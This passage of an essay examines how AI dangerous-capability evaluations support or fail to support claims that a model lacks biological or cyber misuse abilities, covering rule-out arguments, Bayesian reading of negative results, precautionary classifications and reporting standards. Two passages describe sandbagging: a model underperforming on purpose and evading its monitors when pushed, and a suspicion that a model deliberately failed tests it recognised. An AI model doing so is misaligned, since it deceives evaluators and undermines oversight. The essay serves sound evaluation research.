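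Evaluators have to use proxies instead. Vaccaro and colleagues want them to show first that performance on a proxy predicts performance on similar tasks, and suggest that it should explain at least a quarter of the variation. This would be better than assuming the proxy works, but a quarter is a low threshold, and evaluators still wouldn't have tested whether the prediction holds for the dangerous task.

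Finally, the participants differ from the people in the threat profile. Most participants in the laboratory trial were undergraduates who worked fixed hours for pay. A determined attacker might persist for years, or might be much less capable than these students. One of the trial's senior authors told Hindustan Times that researchers still lack good data on whether AI most helps experienced laboratory workers or skilled AI users. Recruiting both groups would answer that question, but the volunteers would still lack an attacker's intent to cause harm.

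These objections are good reasons not to require a full trial for every new model, but question sets are still not an adequate substitute. Where a person has to carry out the harmful task, as in biology, uplift is the right quantity to measure, and question sets can help evaluators decide when a new trial is worth running. Cybersecurity is different because a model can carry out much of an attack itself. A trial that measured only how much the model helped a novice could miss most of the danger if the novice's mistakes limited what the model could do.

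## What a poor score proves, and what "cannot rule out" means

In the laboratory trial of novices, as in many misuse tests, the models helped less than people had feared, and the researchers had to decide how much that proved. A poor score may mean that a model lacks a dangerous ability or that the test missed it, and "the model did not reach our threshold" is true in either case.

### Four possible conclusions

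An evaluator can draw one of four conclusions from a test for a dangerous capability. The examples in the table are about the extortion gang that wants to break into dental practices.

| Conclusion | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The capability was shown | The model did the task, using the ability the evaluator meant to test | It breaks into a copy of a practice's network in one run out of ten |
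| The capability was ruled out | The model failed a test that would almost certainly have revealed the ability | Even with good tools and hundreds of runs, it never gets into an old server that beginners break into within an hour |
| The test was inconclusive | The test can reveal the ability, but the results are too few or too mixed | It fails all ten runs on the copied network, but twice gets within one step of the records |
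| The test could not have told | The result would have been the same with or without the ability | A faulty cable cuts the model off from the server in every run |

A *rule-out conclusion* is an evaluation-based claim that a model lacks a given dangerous capability. It needs the most support, because the evaluator has to know how a model with the capability would have scored. A test that could not have detected the capability can also produce a score of zero, so its result is easy to mistake for a rule-out. More runs may settle an inconclusive result, but they don't help if the test setup is faulty.

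Chemists guard against this mistake by also testing a sample known to contain the substance. An evaluator can likewise ask a human expert to take the test under the same conditions as the model. If the expert fails too, the model's failure is little evidence that it lacks the skill. OpenAI stopped using one test of AI research skills partly because some of the problems had no solution under the test conditions, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

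A retired biology test in the same card may have had a similar flaw. The model had to say which of five designed proteins would bind to a target, but the instructions didn't specify that exactly one would. GPT-6 Astra scored 0%. If a correct answer meant naming only the right protein, picking one at random would have scored about 20%, so the zero probably reflects how the model read the question as well as what it knows about proteins.

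Refusals can also make a score misleading. On 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra got 38 right (63%), well below OpenAI's threshold of 80%. But it refused or sidestepped 16 of the other 22. OpenAI counts those 16 as correct to get a cautious upper limit of 90%. Astra was right on 38 of the 44 questions it did answer (86%), and it would have passed the threshold if it had done as well on the other 16. The 63% is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

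### Why one success can outweigh many failures

A single success sets a lower bound on a model's ability. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that no number of failures sets an upper bound, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether their elicitation was good enough.

The main example is GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, it exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, which are programming mistakes that let an attacker write data where it doesn't belong. With better supporting software from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and all of them when it could try several times. Repeating the original test, even many times, would not have revealed this.

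Evaluators have to check successes too. ExploitBench asks a model to turn known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but in one task it failed to exploit the intended flaw and took control of the program with a different published flaw that it remembered. That attack was evidence of memory rather than of skill with an unfamiliar flaw. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that it couldn't have remembered, because even the software's maintainers didn't know about them.

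### The rule-out argument and its premises

To get from "the model failed the test" to "nobody can use this model to cause the harm", an evaluator needs four premises:

1. Nobody can cause the harm with the model's help unless the model can do the proxy task.
2. The evaluators drew out at least as much ability as any misuser could.
3. The threat profiles cover every route to the harm that a misuser might find.
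4. The result stays true for as long as the developer relies on it.

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want regulators to make developers publish and defend assumptions of this kind. Outside experts would review the defence, and development would stop if the defence was inadequate. Barnett and Thiergart are more optimistic about evaluating misuse than about evaluating AI systems that act harmfully on their own, because a misuse evaluator only has to outdo other people.

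**The proxy is necessary.** A misuser may find a way around the tested step. For example, a model that can't write hacking software may still write a script for persuading a receptionist over the phone to reveal a password. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could answer this objection for misuse if they understood the possible routes as well as the attackers do, since they could then test a step that every route requires.

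OpenAI's practice suggests that such steps are hard to find. Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, classes a model as High in biology if it could meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. Astra scored 41% on a test of correcting faulty laboratory protocols, or 45% with refusals counted as correct, against a threshold of 54%. If the harm required that skill, this score would have excluded the High level. OpenAI sensibly treated Astra as High anyway, because the model passed the thresholds on three other tests. This means that OpenAI regards each test as evidence rather than as a necessary step, so failing one can't support a strict rule-out.

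**Elicitation was adequate.** Evaluators don't need to find a model's absolute limit if they can get more out of it than misusers can. This is the best reply to the obvious objection, the GPT-4 Turbo case. Evaluators may have a version that doesn't refuse and permission to train it further, while the public gets only monitored access. OpenAI used such a version, which it calls "helpful-only", in its tests for the most dangerous biological abilities. Evaluators lose this advantage if the developer publishes the model's parameters or someone steals them. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that evaluators can match a state, whose abilities are secret. The premise is therefore plausible for amateurs who use a monitored service, but weak for intelligence agencies.

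A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag without its monitors noticing when testers pushed it to evade them. This makes the absence of visible sandbagging less reassuring, though it doesn't show that Astra sandbags unprompted. Further training may recover a hidden skill if people have examples of it to train on, but it can't recover the ability to carry out an attack that nobody has thought of.

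**The threat profiles are complete.** Evaluators can't test for a route they haven't imagined, and a model trained on genetic data might identify a biological threat that people miss. One reply is that misuse takes a person who knows about the route, and experts can look for whatever such a person could find. This reply is weaker if the model itself can suggest the route. OpenAI examined this possibility with GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. It asked two leading pandemic scientists to question a version without safeguards, using simple, open-ended prompts like those of an attacker looking for ideas. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes their verdict that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats. This supports the premise, but two experts using minimal prompts can't show that nobody would get better ideas out of the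 model.

**The result has to hold for as long as the model is in use.** People build better tools for a model after its release, and developers make specialised versions. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity and judged it to be below Critical, the next level up. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that by August OpenAI's researchers had used a variant, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to find two unknown flaws in V8 that together let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox. Fortune (2026) reports that Sol also took part in the Hugging Face break-in, together with an unreleased model.

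Neither event proves that the July judgement was wrong. Human researchers worked with the variant, and the unreleased model may have done the hardest parts of the break-in. Still, someone who took "below Critical" as general reassurance would not have expected either event. In response, the developer can limit the claim to a particular version, set of tools and date, and test again when any of these changes. This works for a service that the developer can restrict later, but not for an open-weight model.

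Evaluation works less well for predicting what the next model will be able to do. Developers hope to see *precursor capabilities*, simpler skills that should appear before the dangerous ones and give warning of them. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can show these skills will appear first, or early enough for a developer to react.

If each of the four premises independently had a 90% chance of being true, all four would be true only 66% of the time. The conclusion might still be right when a premise is false, but the argument would no longer support it. Barnett and Thiergart are therefore right that current tests rarely prove that a model lacks a capability. But they go too far in saying that evaluations "do not provide strong evidence about the lack of capabilities". A model's failure on a test can be strong evidence without being proof, depending on how often the test would miss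 the capability in a model that has it.

### How far a negative result should lower the probability

Suppose that before the test an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that the model has the capability. This is her *prior*. The test has a false-alarm rate of 10%, meaning that it wrongly reports the capability in 10% of the models that lack it. Bayes' rule gives the probability that remains after a negative result:

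P(capable | negative) = (prior × miss rate) / [prior × miss rate + (1 − prior) × (1 − false-alarm rate)]

In a group of 1,000 imaginary models, 300 have the capability and 700 don't. The test correctly clears 630 of the 700. How much a poor score proves then depends on how many of the 300 the test wrongly clears.

| How often the test detects the capability | Capable models it misses | Incapable models it clears | Chance that a cleared model is capable |
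|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 630 | 4.5% |
| 50% | 150 | 630 | 19% |
| 90% or 50%, equally likely | 90 | 630 | 12.5% |
| 10% | 270 | 630 | 30% |

If the evaluation detects 90% of dangerous models, a negative result lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 30% to 4.5%, which is strong evidence. At a 50% detection rate, almost one in five cleared models is still dangerous.

An evaluator who doesn't know which rate is right should arrive at 12.5%, slightly above the simple average of the two answers, which is about 12%. A negative result is more common with the weaker test, so getting one makes it slightly more likely that the test is weak. This correction grows as the possible detection rates move further apart.

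The test in the last row cannot distinguish a model that has the capability from one that lacks it. It gives a positive result equally often for both, so the probability stays at 30%.

Repeating the test helps only if the repeats can fail independently. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the whole approach cannot detect the capability, perhaps because the proxy is wrong, and that otherwise the test never errs. Then 60 of the 300 capable models would escape detection however many times the evaluator ran the test, and the chance that a cleared model is capable would be 60 in 760, or about 8%.

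A positive result can also be wrong. With a 90% detection rate, the test flags 270 capable models and 70 incapable ones, so a flagged model has a 79% chance of being capable. A model's success on the test is conclusive only when the evaluator has ruled out leaked answers, loopholes and other causes of false alarms.

Doctors can measure a test's detection rate on patients they know have the disease. Misuse evaluators have no set of models they know could help someone build a biological weapon, so they have to estimate their own tests' detection rate, and two careful people may estimate it very differently.

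### Precautionary classifications in biology

When tests can't rule out a dangerous capability, the developer may still want to release the model. It can then make a *precautionary classification*, which means treating the model as if it had the capability.

Anthropic did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Its models had kept improving at weapons-related tasks, and the company said it could not clearly rule out, as it had for earlier models, that Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. It applied stricter protections without having determined that the model had crossed the threshold. In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and uses software on a person's behalf, as High in biology, and it soon did the same with GPT-5. OpenAI acknowledged in GPT-5's system card that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully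 help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Later evidence has not settled whether either company was right about the capability. The laboratory trial with mid-2025 models suggested less danger than the written tests did, but it could not rule out a doubling of novices' success rate.

In September 2026, fourteen months after releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI was still treating its newest model, Astra, as High in biology as a precaution. Astra had passed three of the four thresholds, with refusals counted as correct, but two of those three tests may be saturated, and OpenAI is considering retiring them. OpenAI also says that further laboratory trials might change its conclusion.

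OpenAI did conclude that it could rule out the Critical level. A model is Critical in biology if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or could complete the whole engineering process without people. OpenAI replaced two older tests, kept one and added three. In each, the model has to predict the results of real experiments.

| What Astra had to predict | Best score | Provisional threshold |
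|---|---|---|
| How well altered shells of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, package | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How mutations affect a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| How well parts of bat coronaviruses enter cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How a virus of bacteria evolves (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Astra fell short of all four thresholds, so OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. The scores are some evidence for that conclusion. But none of the tasks is itself a biological threat, and OpenAI set the thresholds largely from internal discussion and expert opinion and expects to change them. The tests also measure prediction, while OpenAI names coming up with creative ideas as another obstacle to reaching the Critical level.

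OpenAI therefore applied different standards to the two levels. It classed Astra as High because tests could not exclude High capability, and as below Critical because tests did not show Critical capability. The difference is defensible if Critical capability was much less likely before testing. With a prior of 5%, a negative result from a test that detects the capability only half the time still lowers the probability to less than 3%. OpenAI did not publish a prior, so readers can't tell whether it reasoned this way.

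OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, kept the High classification in biology. By then the evidence had become harder to interpret. OpenAI's High-level tests showed a slight decline, while the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, describes mixed changes without a distinct jump in ability. Sequitur also tested how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could carry out alone, but Turner's extracts show that OpenAI had not yet decided what result would be worrying. Without that threshold, even a very low score could not rule anything out.

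In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and deliberately underperformed. He thinks it probably doesn't belong at the Critical level in biology, but he isn't confident of that. Such sandbagging would explain the pattern of scores, but so would tests that measure different skills, and these results don't show which explanation is right. OpenAI has begun preparing for a model that crosses the Critical threshold in biology.

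### From doubt to declaration in cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, OpenAI moved from doubt to a firm conclusion in 25 days. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened (well-protected) real-world systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

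On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company "cannot rule out" this level for Astra. It cited expert views and internal evaluations from the previous few days, but gave no scores. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026), also from OpenAI, said that Astra met it.

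By then it had watched the model attack real products in a laboratory. Its experts supervised but could not offer ideas or steer the research. In 29 hours, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and combined them into a working attack. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they had Astra try again on the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

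These successes show that Astra can find and exploit new flaws in well-protected software. Whether they show that it has reached the Critical level depends on how one reads "many" and "hardened". The security company Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges with real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of its attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI and Irregular may use "hardened" differently. The declaration was therefore based on both a capability that OpenAI had shown and a judgement about how far that capability extends.

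Later evidence mostly supports that judgement. Astra finished AISI's hardest practice network in every completed run, although a fault had made the network easier than AISI intended. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used a later, specialised model to find 81 unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox and to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Those figures indicate how many systems such models can affect, but they don't measure what Astra could do without human researchers.

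A precautionary classification in cybersecurity can be a short stage before a demonstration, because testers can safely try a real attack. Biologists can't, so in biology the classification may last for years.

### What the phrase can hide

Taken literally, "we cannot rule it out" means only that the probability is above some level that the developer hasn't stated. Suppose two developers each get a negative result from a test that detects the capability half the time and has a 10% false-alarm rate. The first developer's probability falls from 5% to about 3%, and the second's falls from 60% to about 45%. Both can truthfully say they cannot rule the capability out.

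On Barnett and Thiergart's strict view, "cannot rule out" would be true of almost any model, including those that developers have classed as safe. The phrase becomes informative when a developer contrasts the model with an earlier one for which it could rule out the risk, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.

OpenAI probably had real doubts when it used the phrase on 7 August, because the evaluations were only days old and the most direct evidence appeared in its later reports. The steps that slowed its own work were better evidence of concern than its wording. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place. But the announcement would have read the same whether OpenAI thought the Critical level was 10% or 80% likely. We can't infer which from the September declaration, because something OpenAI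 thought unlikely could still have turned out to be true.

A developer may prefer the vaguer "cannot rule out" to "probably has", because "probably has" sounds like an admission. It may also use the vaguer phrase to hint at a capability it hasn't demonstrated, because customers want powerful models.

A summary can also leave out doubt. In the summary of its safety assessment for Astra, OpenAI writes that it "determined" the model "reaches" the High level in biology, in the same sentence that reports the Critical level in cybersecurity. Only the detailed biology section explains that the High classification is a precaution. Someone who read just the summary would think that OpenAI had equally good evidence for both, but it had watched Astra break into a browser, while only the results of written tests suggested that the model could help a novice make a weapon.

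## How to state uncertainty alongside a result

OpenAI's summary for Astra used the same wording for an ability the company had observed and one it had only failed to rule out. Giving the evidence and limits for each judgement would have let readers see the difference. A conclusion that states its evidence and limits is a *qualified conclusion*.

### What a qualified conclusion contains

| Element | What the evaluator writes |
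|---|---|
| Claim | What the model can or cannot do, in terms no broader than the test supports |
| Model version and test conditions | The exact version, its refusals and filters, its tools, and its limits on time and computing |
| Threat profile | Who might misuse the model, for which task and with what harm |
| Interval | The range around the result, and whether it applies to these questions or to others like them |
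| Elicitation effort | Who tried to draw out the ability, how and for how long, compared with what the misuser could do |
| Link from test to misuse | How the test resembles the harmful task, and which steps it leaves out |
| Confidence in the method | How far anyone has checked the method against something outside the test |
| Date | When the evaluators ran the test and when the conclusion expires |
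| What would change the conclusion | A result or event that would make the evaluators revise it |

Claims often grow broader than their evidence. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the models could design new proteins using only reasoning and code. It also reported laboratory tests in which proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of attaching to five targets. Both statements may be true, but specialised biology models had helped to supply the sequences and choose the candidates for those tests, as OpenAI discloses in the same summary. Someone who remembered only the headline and the laboratory result would wrongly conclude that GPT-6.2 had designed the tested proteins without help.

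A model's name does not fully identify what the evaluators tested. In October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same parameters as GPT-6 Astra and no extra training, but it refuses less. On one set of questions about biological risk, Astra refused 29.2% and scored 63.3%, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and scored 78.3%. The 15-point gap comes from the difference in refusals, so a report of Astra's score needs to include its refusal rate.

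Tool access can also affect scores. In Astra's system card, OpenAI lowered the score on an outside biology evaluation from 61.6% to 59.2% because Astra had used web search and the models it was compared with had not.

SecureBio reports such conditions more fully than most. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* explains that OpenAI's biological content filters were off during the tests. In its earlier report on GPT-5.5, SecureBio warns that two older models, Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two tests but outscored a pre-release GPT-5.5 on those they answered. That comparison needs a further caveat, because the questions they answered may have been the easier ones.

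### Likelihood and confidence

*Likelihood* is the chance that a claim is true or that an event will happen. *Confidence* is a judgement of how well supported that estimate is. A gambler might put the chance of heads at 50% for both an ordinary coin and one from a magician's pocket. After five heads in a row, he would probably change his estimate only for the magician's coin.

Two evaluators might each estimate a 20% chance that a model would double a novice's success at some dangerous task, one based on three laboratory trials and the other on a hunch about a written test. A new trial might move the first estimate to 17% and the second to 60%. A decision-maker who sees only "20%" cannot tell how valuable it would be to wait for that trial.

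Intelligence analysts and climate scientists have had to state uncertainty alongside their findings for longer than AI evaluators have. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) sets the writing standards for US intelligence analysts, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, has its own guidance. Both assign ranges of probability to ordinary words.

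| Wording | ICD 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (ICD 203), virtually certain (IPCC) | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance (ICD 203), about as likely as not (IPCC) | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance (ICD 203), exceptionally unlikely (IPCC) | 1–5% | 0–1% |

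American intelligence analysts call an event with a 60% chance "likely", while the IPCC calls it "about as likely as not", so an evaluator who uses these terms has to say which scale they come from. It's safer to give the number too. In experiments by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, readers often took the IPCC's "very likely" to mean well below 90%, and they made smaller errors when the text gave the numerical range beside the words.

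Numerical probabilities are essential for catastrophic harms because the lowest category on each verbal scale is too broad. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers both a 1 in 100 chance and a 1 in a million chance, but the expected number of deaths from the same attack would be 10,000 times higher at the first probability than at the second.

ICD 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The same rule would be useful in system cards, since "we are highly confident that misuse is unlikely" is easy to misread as "misuse is highly unlikely". Under the directive, analysts should also separate information from assumptions and, where appropriate, name the signs that would change their judgement.

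The IPCC bases its confidence in a finding on the evidence, which it rates as limited, medium or robust, and on the agreement within that evidence, which it rates as low, medium or high. For GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities in biology, OpenAI's own tests showed a slight decline at the High level and a small gain at the Critical level, while Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found mixed results. That is limited evidence with low agreement, so confidence should be low. The IPCC normally gives likelihoods only for findings in which it has high confidence, so an evaluator following its rule would give no probability here. This seems too strict for misuse, because somebody still has to decide whether to release the model, and without a probability from the evaluators, they will rely on their own estimate. A rough probability is more useful than none, as long as the evaluator openly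 presents it as a judgement.

Medicine has the most explicit procedure, a system for rating evidence called GRADE. Reviewers start randomised trials at "high" certainty and observational studies at "low". They then lower the rating for specific faults: a risk of bias, conflicting results, a wide confidence interval, signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished, or *indirectness*, meaning that the patients, treatment or outcome studied differ from the ones in question. They can also raise the rating, for example when the effect is very large.

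GRADE would make reviewers of misuse tests name the faults that lower their confidence in a result. For example, a reviewer might use Active Site's laboratory trial of novices to judge whether a late-2026 model would help a determined amateur produce a dangerous virus. The trial was randomised, so its evidence starts at "high". The reviewer would take off at least one level because the interval allows both a large fall and a doubling in the success rate, and at least one more for indirectness, because paid students used 2025 models to make a harmless virus. The final rating would be "low" or "very low". Another reviewer might take off a different number of levels, but would have to say which fault they judged differently.

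These systems rely on outcome data that misuse evaluations lack. In 2014 David Mandel and Alan Barnes compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what later happened, and found the analysts well calibrated and, if anything, too cautious. Nobody can check an estimated 20% chance that a model gives a terrorist decisive help in this way, because there are no cases to count. Medical reviewers using GRADE usually have some trials that measured the outcome patients care about, but no study of biological misuse can measure the outcome of concern. Nearly all the evidence would therefore rate "low" or "very low", and the ratings would do little to distinguish a good study from a poor one.

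Evaluators can still forecast results they will be able to check, such as the outcome of the next trial or the next model's score. When Active Site's researchers planned their trial, they predicted that far more people in both groups would complete the core tasks than actually did. A few dozen published forecasts like this would show how reliable an evaluator's "20%" is for measurements, though not necessarily for attacks.

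### What system cards leave out

STREAM, short for A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports, covers most of the elements of a qualified conclusion. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published it as *STREAM (ChemBio)* in August 2025, after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its 28 criteria, divided into six groups, apply to chemical and biological question sets and similar automated tests.

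| Group | Examples of what the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The threat the test addresses, results that would rule a capability in or out, and a sample question |
| Test construction and scoring | The number and type of questions, and how well the graders agree |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards left on, and the methods used to draw out the ability |
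| Model performance | The average or best score, its uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | How human experts did on the same test, or why there is no such comparison |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have falsified it, a forecast for the near future, the time allowed for interpretation before release, and notable disagreements |

Each criterion has a minimum version that earns partial credit and a fuller version that earns full credit. The checklist has no criterion for a probability or a separate confidence level, so a developer could meet every criterion and still leave the reader unsure how likely the conclusion is to be right. STREAM also grades only the report, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if the developer describes it well.

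Two months later, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to the system cards of OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the three researchers separately judged every criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three then discussed the disagreements and settled a few by majority vote. They also sent their findings to the companies for comment. Some of STREAM's criteria are alternatives to each other, and the researchers counted 23 criteria in their comparison.

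| System card | Criteria at least partly met for its best-reported test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 that applied |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met, in part or in full, by at least one of the three cards, so developers could improve a good deal just by copying each other. Google gave confidence intervals for its virology test but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no intervals. None of the cards met the other seven criteria, which most notably include a sample question, full details of elicitation, and the results that would have falsified the conclusion. The last omission is the most serious, because it leaves readers unable to tell whether any result would have changed the developer's conclusion.

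A missing detail can hide a change in ability. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks a single answer. When SecureBio ran the harder version, in which the model has to find every correct statement, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version had probably saturated. OpenAI did name its format, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended one, but few readers could have worked out what the choice implied.

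Adding the missing information can cause new errors. Reed and colleagues compared Google's results with human expert scores and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the others. But the researchers note that the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did, so it remains unclear how the model compares with experts on that test.

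The comparison is a fair guide to reporting habits in spring 2025, but not to the whole industry. The researchers chose three of the most detailed cards available, so typical ones were probably worse. All three researchers also helped write STREAM, which the developers could not have followed because it did not exist when they wrote the cards. Reed and colleagues' impression is that cards have become more detailed over time.

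### Guidance, duties and the wider record

NIST AI 800-2, the January 2026 draft guide to automated benchmark tests, applies beyond chemistry and biology, and one of its three parts covers analysing and reporting results. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff, but also for people who read evaluation reports when buying or installing an AI system. NIST asked commenters which practices were established and which were still emerging, and when automated tests are less useful than other kinds. An evaluator can therefore use the draft as a checklist but can't cite it as proof that her method is mature. Under AI 800-3, NIST's companion report on statistics, she must also decide whether her uncertainty interval covers only the test's own questions or similar ones too, which a general request to state uncertainty leaves open.

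Like both of those documents, the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter is also more demanding, and commits signatories to evaluations that others can reproduce and that have internal and external validity. Internal validity means that the result is not an artefact of the test, so the company needs enough questions, repeated runs and a check that the questions were not in the training data. For external validity, the company documents how the test setting differs from real use. It also has to elicit the model's capabilities as well as misusers realistically could.

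Before releasing a model in the EU, a signatory sends the European Commission's AI Office a report that explains why it considers the risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. These conditions are close to the falsification conditions that all three system cards lacked. The company also supplies sample inputs and outputs from its evaluations. The public may get much less, since signatories publish only a summary, and only where it is needed to assess or reduce the risk. The AI Act requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art. In a young field the state of the art may be immature, so a company can fully meet this requirement with a method that nobody has validated.

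*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) made it clearer how far ordinary reporting falls short. It combined several public databases into one record of about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, and identified the exact subset and scoring rule behind each score. For example, a GPT-5 score of 99.4% on "MATH" was for the advanced part of a 500-question version.

The records for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the maximum answer length. Where both a developer and an outsider had reported a result, the outsiders had recorded 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. The typical benchmark had 10.7% of the recommended documentation.

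In one study, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a result from only one party. Where several organisations had reported scores for the same pair, the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half the cases. The study covers all kinds of benchmarks, few of them about misuse, and it may have counted a setting as missing if the developer mentioned it only in the text of a long PDF. Still, if half of repeated measurements disagree by that much, a single developer's score on an unrepeated test warrants a wider margin than its sampling error suggests.

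### The "exploratory" biology tests for GPT-6.2

OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 goes beyond the 2025 cards in some ways. It includes outside testers' findings that conflict with OpenAI's own, as STREAM recommends, and it labels several biology tests "exploratory". Turner quotes OpenAI's descriptions of these tests at length.

Bio-Probe gives a model descriptions of an experiment and a biological hypothesis, and has it predict the probability that the experiment will support the hypothesis. Seven academics gave OpenAI 21 results from 2025 or 2026 that they had not yet shared publicly. EUREKA-Bench has the model invent methods for prediction tasks in computational biology, such as predicting how a virus that infects bacteria interacts with its host. It scores each method's accuracy and novelty separately. In Sequitur's simulated laboratory, GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA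 of three harmless organisms and check the results without human steering. This work would take weeks in a real laboratory.

In medical research, researchers use exploratory analyses to form ideas, not to test them. If OpenAI means "exploratory" in the same sense, the label is a useful warning against basing a risk classification on these scores alone. But a test can deserve the label because its method is unproven, because its connection to misuse is unclear, or because no one has decided what score would be worrying. These reasons call for different responses, and readers can't tell from the label which one applies. OpenAI is more specific about Sequitur's test, admitting that it has no threshold yet. It also explains how EUREKA-Bench relates to misuse, saying that scientific creativity could open routes to threats that are hard to foresee.

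Bio-Probe uses unpublished results, which the model can't have seen in training or look up, so leaked answers are very unlikely to inflate its score. But it has only 21 hypotheses. If a model predicted 15 of them correctly (an invented number), the exact 95% interval would run from 48% to 89%, so the model might predict results very well or no better than a coin flip. Because results from the same academic may resemble each other and there are only seven academics, the true uncertainty could be larger still.

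To interpret such a score, a reader would also need to know how many of the 21 hypotheses the experiments supported. If it was 15, a model that always answered "yes" would do equally well. The reader would need to know how the seven academics' colleagues would have done and how OpenAI turned probabilities into a score. A common choice is the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. A forecast of 80% for a hypothesis that proves correct scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Outsiders can't repeat the test to fill these gaps while the results are private, and the test loses its main strength once the academics publish them.

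There is also doubt about what Bio-Probe measures. The forum post *evaluating llm hypothesis generation in biology is hard* argues that wrong ideas in science often prove useful, and that only an experiment can show how useful. On this view, a model that predicts results well may be good at recognising hypotheses that are likely to be right without being good at proposing the surprising one that leads to a new threat.

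The greatest danger is that a developer treats an exploratory result as evidence when it is reassuring and dismisses it as an experiment when it is not. OpenAI could prevent this by deciding beforehand how it will use such results. For example, it could commit to running a larger test after a high score on Bio-Probe, and to never counting a low score towards a lower classification. A short account of the surprising results would also help. The blogger thezvi complains that OpenAI should have some idea why certain scores fell and wishes it were more curious about them.

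### Rewriting an overclaim

Suppose a developer announces, "The model poses no biological risk; it scored below experts." This reasoning is common.

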